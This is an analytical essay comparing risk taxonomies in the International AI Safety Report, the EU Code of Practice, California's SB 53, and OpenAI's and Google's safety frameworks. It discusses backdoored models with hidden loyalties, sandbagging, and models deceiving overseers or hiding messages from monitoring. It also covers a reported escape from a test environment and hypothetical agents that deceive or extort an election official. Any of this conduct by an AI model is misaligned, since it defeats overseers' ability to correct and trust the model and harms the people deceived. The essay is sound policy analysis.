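Tampering means secretly interfering with the development of an AI system to change how it behaves once it is in use. An attacker might insert a backdoor, which makes the model behave in a particular way when it encounters a certain trigger, or influence its training so that it pursues a hidden objective. Some researchers worry that one person or a small group could gain great influence this way if the model were capable and widely used. A hidden objective that serves such a person or group is sometimes called a hidden loyalty.

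Bengio and colleagues discuss tampering in a box in the section on cyberattacks, alongside other attacks on AI systems such as planting malicious instructions in material a model reads. They report that researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but that nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice. Some experts expect ordinary security measures to prevent it.

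Classifying tampering as a cyberattack makes sense for prevention, since the defences include controlling who can access the training data and code. But once the altered model is in use, it acts against the intentions of its developer and users, which makes it misaligned by the usual definition. If it also hides its aim and resists correction, its overseers face much the same problem as if it had acquired the aim by accident.

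The loss-of-control section includes a box on how misalignment arises, and both of the causes it lists are accidents. In *goal misspecification*, the developer or user gives the system a goal that imperfectly represents what they want. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. For example, an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place ignored the coin when researchers moved it, and went to the old location. Sabotage would be an obvious third entry. The section mentions that someone might order a system to escape control, but not that someone might corrupt it before its owners first switch it on.

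### Active and passive loss of control

In *active* loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over important decisions and stop exercising meaningful oversight. They may do this because the systems' decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to check, because they trust the systems, or because competition pushes them to delegate more than they would like.

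Bengio described both kinds in the 2025 edition's section on loss of control. A diagram there sorted scenarios by whether AI systems actively undermine control and, if so, whether someone designed or instructed them to. This classification is better than the report's three broad categories because it puts each scenario in only one place and separates out the deliberate cases.

A year later, the report had reduced passive loss of control to a footnote and a glossary entry. According to the footnote, the loss of control section covers the active kind, while the section on human autonomy, under systemic risks, partly discusses scenarios similar to the passive kind. Placing these scenarios under systemic risks makes sense, because people can hand over too many decisions to AI without any malfunction.

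The autonomy section covers passive loss of control only partly, because it is mostly about individuals. It reports that clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI support. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These findings help to explain how oversight could weaken, but a society can lose control passively even if no individual's judgement gets worse. For example, a ministry might let an AI system decide all benefit claims, and officials who are able to spot a bad decision might have only ten seconds to check each file.

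Bengio and colleagues discuss effects on that scale in a short passage on gaps in the evidence. They mention the argument that declining skills could leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, but call such possibilities highly speculative. The extreme version, which some writers call gradual disempowerment, therefore doesn't clearly fit any risk category in the 2026 edition.

### A change in the definition

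Both editions describe loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control. The 2025 edition adds "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition keeps that wording in its executive summary and glossary, but its section on loss of control instead requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

The same case can count as loss of control under one version and not the other. Suppose a system has copied itself across several cloud providers, and engineers know they could remove it by shutting all of them down for a week. The path to regaining control is clear but ruinously expensive, so this is loss of control under the newer wording but arguably not under the older one. The reverse could happen if a system locked out its operators, who had no idea what to do until an engineer found a forgotten password that evening. They would have had no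 clear path to regaining control for a few hours, but the remedy would have cost almost nothing.

The newer wording also includes severity in the definition. Bengio had stressed that loss of control need not be catastrophic, and compared it to computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. Bengio and colleagues instead concentrate on particularly severe scenarios, and refer readers to the section on reliability for systems that merely behave in unintended ways.

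Some cases fall between the sections on loss of control and reliability. In the third version of the election story, a system misleads voters about the candidates who have promised to switch it off. If its developer notices a week after the vote and deletes it in an afternoon, the deception may already have changed the result, but regaining control was easy, so this was not loss of control. The case does not fit well under reliability either, because that section is mainly about invented facts, faulty code, bad advice and agents that bungle their tasks, and this system did not make a mistake.

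### What happened to surveillance

Brundage and colleagues grouped surveillance, persuasion and deception under political security. Persuasion and deception each appear several times in the 2026 edition, but its chapter on risks has no section on surveillance.

Surveillance never had a section of its own in the International AI Safety Report. The 2025 edition covered it mainly under privacy, which it classed as a systemic risk and divided into leaks of training data, leaks of information during use, and "intentional harm risks" from malicious actors. The last group is malicious use, though the report classed it under systemic risks. It included tracking people across websites by their faces or writing style. The privacy section also mentioned using AI to watch individuals on video and take notes on their behaviour, and listed enhanced mass surveillance among the matters that needed more research.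 The report covered the monitoring of employees separately, under labour market risks.

Bengio and colleagues then narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped privacy, bias, environmental impacts and copyright, leaving these broader concerns to other assessments such as that of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Most of the assessment's coverage of surveillance was in the privacy section, so it was dropped too.

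Surveillance seems to have been dropped as a side effect of being classified under privacy. Some of the governments that nominate the advisory panel closely monitor their citizens and might have wanted the topic removed, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and the same cut removed topics of no interest to state security services.

Leaving out surveillance is harder to defend on the edition's own criterion. Much surveillance falls outside the scope, since a dedicated face recognition system is not general-purpose AI. But the 2018 argument about cost becomes stronger as general-purpose models get better at reading and combining records. The 2026 edition came out in the same month as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, which makes such models.

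Suppose a general-purpose model had flagged Avinash, the office worker in the 2018 scenario. A mistaken flag would belong under reliability. If the system had worked as the government intended, the case would count as malicious use only if someone considered the government malicious.

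## Categories with legal force: the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The International AI Safety Report is not binding, so the overlaps between its categories do little harm. The European Union and California have written similar lists into rules for the companies that build the most capable models. Under such rules, overlap creates some extra paperwork for a company, but a danger that fits no category may go untested and unreported.

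Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. This definition applies whether or not anyone intended the harm.

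Article 55 is short, and a code of practice supplies the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, which was published on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means.

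### From five types of risk to four specified ones

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) puts four specified risks on every provider's list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The provider must also search for any other risks that its own model might pose and add them to the list.

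The EU Code of Practice starts its search for risks from five types, which it calls "distinct but in some cases overlapping": risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. At this stage it sorts risks only by what might be harmed, though a large enough attack would harm all five at once.

After compiling the candidates, the provider examines their nature, for example how fast the harm would happen and whether anyone could reverse it. It also examines their sources, which the code lists as 14 *capabilities* (what a model can do), 10 *propensities* (what it tends to do), and 13 *affordances* and other circumstances, such as the tools a model can use and the number of people who use it. A model that can plan weeks ahead, tends to resist changes to its goals and has access to a company's servers would have one source of each kind. The International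 AI Safety Report's three conditions for loss of control are much the same, probably because Yoshua Bengio chaired both that report and one of the code's working groups.

At this stage, the Code lists misalignment among the propensities and the number and motivation of malicious actors among the circumstances, so neither misuse nor misalignment is a type of risk. Either can contribute to any of the five types of harm. This is tidier than the Safety Report's division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, because a provider can record both a malicious and a technical source for a single danger.

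The four specified risks are less neatly organized because they are not sorted by a single criterion. The list seems to reflect what experts were most worried about in 2025, which is a reasonable basis for choosing compulsory tests but not for a classification.

For each of the four specified risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The provider may develop, sell or use the model only if it judges all the systemic risks acceptable. It must explain that judgement in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

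### Deception under two headings

Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Unlike the 2026 Safety Report, they do not require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Difficulty of reversal is only one of six characteristics that can contribute to a risk being systemic. They want readers to settle doubts about the appendix by considering the probability and severity of harm, so a chatbot that locks out its operators for an evening would presumably not count.

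The definition also applies regardless of intent, so it covers a person who orders a system to escape human control. However, the example causes listed after it all concern the model: misalignment, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to new goals, power-seeking, and building other AI systems autonomously. A provider that used these examples as a checklist could easily overlook cases where a person gives the order.

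The Code of Practice defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The victims must be either high-stakes decision-makers or a large number of people, and the methods include persuasion, deception and messages tailored to the individual. The code's entries on CBRN and cyber offence mention malicious actors, but this one does not. The definition clearly covers a party that orders a flood of false messages. A firm that trains a system to win attention is a harder case, because the distortion is a by-product of the firm's strategy rather than its aim, and the firm could argue that it is therefore not "strategic".

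Deception appears in both definitions, as a cause of loss of control and as a means of manipulation. The code's glossary uses one definition of the word for both, which is almost the same as the Safety Report's and includes evading oversight. If a model hides a dangerous ability from the executive who decides whether to release the model, that executive is arguably a high-stakes decision-maker, so the concealment could count as both harmful manipulation and a sign of loss of control.

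This overlap seems harmless, and may even be useful if it leads two teams to look for the same behaviour. Samwald and colleagues also require evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deceives them during any test, including those for biological weapons or hacking. If a model hides its abilities, all the other results are less reliable.

The Code's security rules also don't separate people from AI. The Code defines an insider threat as a hostile operation by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. Its term "(self-)exfiltration" covers both the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and a model copying itself out. This makes sense because some of the same measures, such as limiting access to the weights, work against both.

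### How privacy and discrimination lost their place

The drafters had to take account of *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act, which mentions risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase comes from the declaration governments issued at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Read strictly, it does not cover someone who causes a loss of control on purpose.

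The recital then lists more specific dangers without assigning them to either side, including CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, self-replication, bias and discrimination, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. It lists disinformation and harm to privacy together, as threats to democratic values and human rights. In the final code, disinformation falls largely under harmful manipulation, and privacy is not listed among the four risks.

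The list changed several times during drafting. The first draft, which Oliver, Peukert and colleagues published in November 2024, had six categories: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Providers were also to consider who was driving a risk and whether anyone intended it. The final version's characteristics of a systemic risk include neither question, which is a pity, because separate answers would have helped with cases that are partly misuse and partly loss of control.

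The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) divided the risks into two tiers. Providers had to assess the first tier, which still included large-scale illegal discrimination, and could choose whether to consider the second. Digital rights groups objected that this made most threats to fundamental rights optional, even though the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) nevertheless moved discrimination to the optional tier. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act then complained to the Commission that the code was narrowing what they had agreed.

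The final text partly addresses the objection. When providers search for further risks, they must draw on examples that include privacy, democratic processes, non-discrimination and the concentration of power, though the appendix does not mention surveillance by name. A provider may still conclude that none of these examples is systemic in its case. It must then describe to the AI Office how it searched, but it need not define any tiers.

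A decent argument for this ranking is that a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, and much weaker software can discriminate against job applicants or recognise faces. Other parts of the Act deal with many such uses. The argument is weaker for the kind of surveillance that worried Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, because that danger grows with a model's abilities.

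### California's tests of size and conduct

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers a smaller set of dangers. The law applies to frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

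To be a "catastrophic risk" under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a danger must pass a test of size and a test of conduct. It must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

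- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

California's threshold is far lower than Chin's or Grey and Segerie's, but it counts only bodily harm and property damage, which excludes harms such as an annulled election. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated online campaign, and the country had to vote again. AI's part in that campaign was unclear, but even if a frontier model had run all of it, it would not have created a catastrophic risk under California's definition.

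The three kinds of conduct do not divide neatly into misuse and loss of control. The first is mostly misuse, since a person must intend to obtain the weapon, and the third resembles loss of control. The second depends on whether the AI acts autonomously, regardless of whether a person intended the harm. The law therefore treats an agent that robs a bank on a criminal's instructions, but without supervision, the same as an agent that robs one without being told to.

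The autonomy condition oddly excludes cyberattacks that people closely supervise. Suppose a gang uses a frontier model to attack a hospital network, checks each step before the model takes it, and causes the deaths of 60 patients. Because the model had human oversight and did not evade anyone's control, the danger of such an attack is not a catastrophic risk under the wording of the definition, although the danger of the same attack by an unsupervised agent would be. Existing criminal law doesn't explain the exclusion, since it covers people who make nerve gas as well as the gang, and the legislature still listed help with chemical weapons. The EU code has no such gap, because its entry on cyber offence covers any model that significantly helps with large attacks.

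The definition covers persuasion and deception of the public only when they involve theft or extortion, so an agent that tricked a million voters would not qualify. An agent that tricked a company's treasurer into transferring $1.2 billion could, because the law specifies that theft includes theft by false pretences. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, much as the EU's AI Act excludes national security.

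Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. All covered developers must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the same office. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking promises in its own framework. Unlike the EU code, the law does not make release depend on a finding that the risks are acceptable.

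### An agent deceives an election official

Suppose a campaign consultant gives an AI agent an email account, tells it to make sure the count in one district goes well, and goes on holiday. The agent emails the official in charge of the count, posing as a lawyer from the national election authority. Over two weeks it convinces her that 4,000 valid postal votes are void. She excludes them and the wrong candidate wins. Nobody is hurt, and repeating the vote costs $3 million.

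It is unclear whether this is misuse, because the consultant may have wanted fraud or only wanted the agent to arrange some observers. Neither the Code of Practice nor SB 53 requires an answer to that question.

The case counts as harmful manipulation under the EU code because the official is probably a high-stakes decision-maker and the method was deception. The developer should have considered such scenarios before release, tested how well the model manipulates people, decided what level of ability would be unacceptable, and reported the results to the AI Office. It might also have to report a serious incident after the event. The most likely ground is a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which must be reported within 15 days. That ground would be easier to argue if the vote were for the European Parliament, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees free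 elections to it.

Under SB 53, the developer would not have to test for this or report it, because the harm is much too small and deceiving an official about postal votes is not on the law's list of conduct. If the developer's published framework promised to test for manipulation, the state could perhaps enforce that promise.

Small changes to the story affect the two texts differently:

| What the agent does | Specified risk in the EU code | Conduct listed in SB 53 | Report due under SB 53? |
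| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceives the official, and the consultant could stop it at any time | Harmful manipulation | None | No |
| Threatens to ruin the official unless she excludes the votes | Harmful manipulation, arguably | Extortion without oversight | No |
| Deceives the official and ignores the consultant's order to stop | Harmful manipulation and loss of control | Evading control | Only if the loss of control injures or kills someone |
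| Deceives the official and hides its messages from the developer's monitoring | Harmful manipulation and probably loss of control | Evading control, arguably | Possibly |
| Deceives the official, and a riot over the result seriously injures 60 people | Harmful manipulation | None | No |

The threat counts as extortion because the definition in California's penal code includes obtaining an official act from a public officer through fear. It is still not a catastrophic risk because the harm is too small. The riot does enough harm, but it does not qualify either because the agent's conduct is not on the list.

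Under SB 53, one kind of critical safety incident is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, but nobody needs to be injured. In the variation with hidden messages, the developer might therefore have 15 days to report that the agent deceived the developer, but no duty to report that it deceived the official. In effect, the law covers only one of the two meanings of deception, the one that belongs to loss of control.

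That choice can be defended. Lawmakers can count deaths and measure damage in dollars, but it is hard to say when persuasion becomes manipulation, and American courts give political speech strong protection. A state agency that decided which election messages were harmful would also have some power over elections. But a law could require developers to test a model and publish the results without censoring anyone, so these are better reasons not to regulate the content of messages than to leave manipulation out of risk assessments.

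### The first year of enforcement

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

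By then, an incident had already exposed the difference between the two texts. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. By October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the new powers.

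The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, whether a person or the model was responsible. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower than the code's list of reportable incidents. It covers death and serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company that has not signed the code has more room to argue that it need not report one.

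California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most types of critical safety incident under the law require an injury, a death or catastrophic harm. The exception, deceiving the developer, is subject to the same conditions that applied to the hidden messages. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier, broader SB 1047, blamed Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047.

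## Persuasion and manipulation in company safety frameworks

Some AI companies kept lists of dangers before the EU and California required them. In a *safety framework*, a developer names the abilities it will test for in new models, sets levels at which each ability becomes dangerous and describes the safeguards it will add at each level. The treatment of persuasion in these documents has varied between companies and over time. OpenAI included it in 2023, removed it in 2025 and brought it back under another name in 2026. Google treats it as a kind of misuse.

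### OpenAI's 2023 scale

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy or improve itself. It rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and promised not to release a model that still rated above medium after safeguards.

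OpenAI's persuasion ratings compared a model with human persuaders. A model rated low was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. One rated medium matched an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. One rated high matched "a country-wide change agent", and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI was also worried about cost, because strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, while a model could produce anything up to its own level for almost nothing.

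Because OpenAI rated what a model could do, the scale applied equally to all three versions of the election story, whoever was behind the false messages. OpenAI also put its deception tests under persuasion. The top of the scale was vague, because OpenAI did not define "country-wide change agent", and it is hard to imagine an experiment comparing a chatbot with one.

In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories.

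### Removal from the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI moved persuasion out in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, has only three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To join them, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
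- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** thousands of people could die or suffer grave injuries, or the economic damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale or cost or with the same kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

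OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail. Severity is the most likely, since the same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm. A stolen election does not directly kill anyone, and its economic cost is hard to estimate. Persuasion also tends to work slowly, and opponents can answer it, although they may not be able to reverse an election result. Persuasion comes closer to meeting the "net new" criterion because, although propaganda is ancient, no campaign in 2021 could afford a skilled persuader for every voter.

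OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lists restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations to find and disrupt influence operations. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards that show where content came from.

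Deception of overseers stayed in the framework. OpenAI created a second list, of "research categories", for dangers that did not yet meet the five criteria, and this list also leaves out persuasion. One category, undermining safeguards, includes deception and collusion with the systems that monitor a model. Another is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real use.

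The 2025 framework handles misuse and misalignment sensibly. For each tracked capability, OpenAI considers one set of safeguards against a malicious user and another against a misaligned model, so it doesn't have to decide in advance whether hacking is a misuse or a misalignment risk. Persuasion is no longer a tracked capability, so this approach doesn't cover it. Most of the measures that replaced it concern users. A ban on political campaigning may stop the party in the election story, but it gives nobody a reason to test whether a model manipulates people on its own initiative. The Model Spec does set rules for the model's conduct, but setting rules doesn't test whether the model follows them.

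### The objections

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), several critics called the removal of persuasion a mistake. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, pointed out that language models were getting more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as their systems were "inching up" on them. Courtney Radsch, a researcher at Brookings and other institutes, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states.

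Radsch's point is a good argument for protecting those groups, but a weaker one for a category in a framework about catastrophes, unless the combined harm to such groups is catastrophic.

An AI safety researcher from another organisation, speaking anonymously, defended OpenAI. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is difficult to test for before release. He also called the risk more amorphous and ambivalent than chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Persuasive skill can spread a lie or talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, but biology and hacking also have good and bad uses, and OpenAI's framework introduces both categories by describing their benefits. The difficulty of testing is a better defence, although researchers have since run several large experiments on persuasion.

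### The return of manipulation in 2026

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). It covers the code's four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore covers persuasion again, under the EU's name for it, but only in the document it wrote for legal purposes. The Preparedness Framework, which the company still calls the foundation of its approach, leaves persuasion out.

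OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior". The EU code refers to "behaviour or beliefs" and mentions high-stakes decision-makers as possible targets. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. These examples suggest human planners, so the entry reads like a description of misuse, even though the definition does not require a human manipulator.

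OpenAI has published a summary of the framework that the EU code requires. The summary sets out three tiers of capability for each of three risks but none for the fourth, harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. OpenAI may have tiers for manipulation that it left out of the summary.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses manipulation better than testing before release. This is at least partly right for influence operations. If 300 accounts ask for variations on the same slogan, an investigator can see the pattern, but a test of a single conversation would miss it. However, monitoring after release comes too late if a model has already persuaded its developer's staff to release it.

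### A definition of loss of control from two laws

OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines wording from the EU code and SB 53. The inability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" comes from the EU code. Evading the controls of a developer or user comes from SB 53, as does autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

OpenAI lists both evading control and committing a crime without oversight as examples of an inability to control the model, but the two do not fit together well. The Californian law treats them as separate kinds of conduct, and it counts the crime even if somebody ordered it.

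Suppose a blackmailer tells an agent to threaten 2,000 people with the release of private photographs, then goes to bed. The agent follows its instructions exactly and would stop if the blackmailer told it to. Nobody has lost the ability to direct it, so under the EU's wording this is clearly misuse. But nobody supervised the extortion, and OpenAI gives unsupervised extortion as an example of loss of control.

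Fraud raises a similar problem. If an unsupervised agent tricks a company's treasurer into transferring money, the trick is theft under Californian law and therefore counts as loss of control. It also counts as harmful manipulation because it distorts the treasurer's behaviour. In a compliance document, such overlaps probably lead mainly to some extra testing. They would matter more to anyone who used the definition to count incidents, because some incidents recorded as loss of control would involve models that had followed their instructions.

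OpenAI also uses two thresholds for severe harm. The 2026 document uses SB 53's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below those in the Preparedness Framework. Manipulation can meet this lower threshold more easily. A wave of automated fraud could plausibly cause $1 billion in damage, though it might not count as a single incident.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The changes in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and the security of research environments, and OpenAI did not mention persuasion.

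The Model Spec, which is supposed to deal with political manipulation, has changed too. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new list of risk sources consists of third-party manipulation, failures originating with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. "Manipulation" here means outsiders steering the model, so the word now has two meanings in OpenAI's documents. The old list separated misaligned goals from execution errors, a distinction Mowshowitz would have kept. Under the new list, misleading a voter to serve the chatbot's own aim and getting the election date wrong are both failures originating with the model.

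### Google classes manipulation as misuse

Google added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Version 3.1 (2026) lists it as one of three misuse risks, alongside CBRN and cyber attacks. A separate part covers misalignment and machine-learning research and development (the use of models to speed up or automate AI research).

Google defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model's capabilities to cause harm, but its threshold for manipulation does not mention threat actors. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Google could apply the same test to a model that manipulates people on its own initiative. Like OpenAI, Google describes its work on manipulation as exploratory, but it has set a threshold.

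Google's framework classes manipulation as a misuse risk, which determines which safeguards apply. For misuse risks, Google requires deployment safeguards only when it releases a model outside the company. For misalignment risks, it also requires them for high-risk internal uses, such as building its own security infrastructure. A model that reached the manipulation threshold could therefore be used inside Google without any safeguards against manipulation, even though the people who oversee it also work there.

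Google would still assess the risk of misalignment if the model had enough "stealth" and "situational awareness" to undermine human control. It defines stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness as the ability to discover and use relevant details about the model's own setting. A model that openly argued an engineer into giving it more access would not need much stealth, so this assessment could miss it. But a model that is very good at persuasion will probably be good at the other two as well, so the assessment may miss fewer such models than the definitions suggest.

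Google recommends the same level of security against theft for all three misuse risks. It argues that stricter security for a manipulative model would hold back innovation too much, because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. This argument resembles OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, but Google uses it to limit its precautions, while OpenAI's requirement helps exclude a risk altogether.

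Other companies have simpler lists. xAI and NAVER both divide risks into misuse and loss of control. Manipulation can fit in either category, but the company must first decide whether a person using the model or the model itself is doing the manipulating, and a test of persuasive ability cannot show which. Microsoft's original framework, from February 2025, tracked CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, but not persuasion.

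### Manipulation without instructions to manipulate

Google's classification would be easier to defend if models manipulated people only on request. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested something close to this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, as opposed to persuasion with facts and sound arguments.

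Akbulut and colleagues asked each participant for an opinion on a policy, an investment or a food supplement, then gave them more information about it. About a third read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. The rest talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and that was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

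Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment for a cause. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers revealed this at the end.

In the policy studies, a language model searched the conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of responses from the model without that instruction.

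The 8.8% figure is decent evidence that models sometimes manipulate people without being asked to. A charity that set up a chatbot to promote a policy, and told it to be honest, might find that about one reply in eleven put improper pressure on people. It seems wrong to call that misuse, since the charity only wanted the chatbot to persuade.

It is not clearly misalignment either. The instructions ruled out deception but not appeals to guilt or fear, and a model can make people feel guilty by telling them the truth. A person had also given the model its hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues did not include a model with no persuasive goal, which would have been a better test of whether models manipulate people unprompted.

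In the policy studies, the model ordered to manipulate and the model without those orders both changed more opinions than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. In the investment studies, the orders helped only to strengthen opinions that people already leaned towards. In the health studies, the model with the orders reversed more opinions than the cards or the other model, and the model without them was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

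More frequent manipulation therefore did not reliably mean more influence on people, so a developer that measures only one will not learn the other. Results also varied by country, with India usually differing from Britain and the United States, so a company cannot safely assume that results from one country apply everywhere.

### Is persuasion severe enough?

OpenAI's strongest reason for dropping persuasion was that the harm is not severe enough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive current models are. It reports four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The table shows how many points their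 ratings changed, compared with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

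In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

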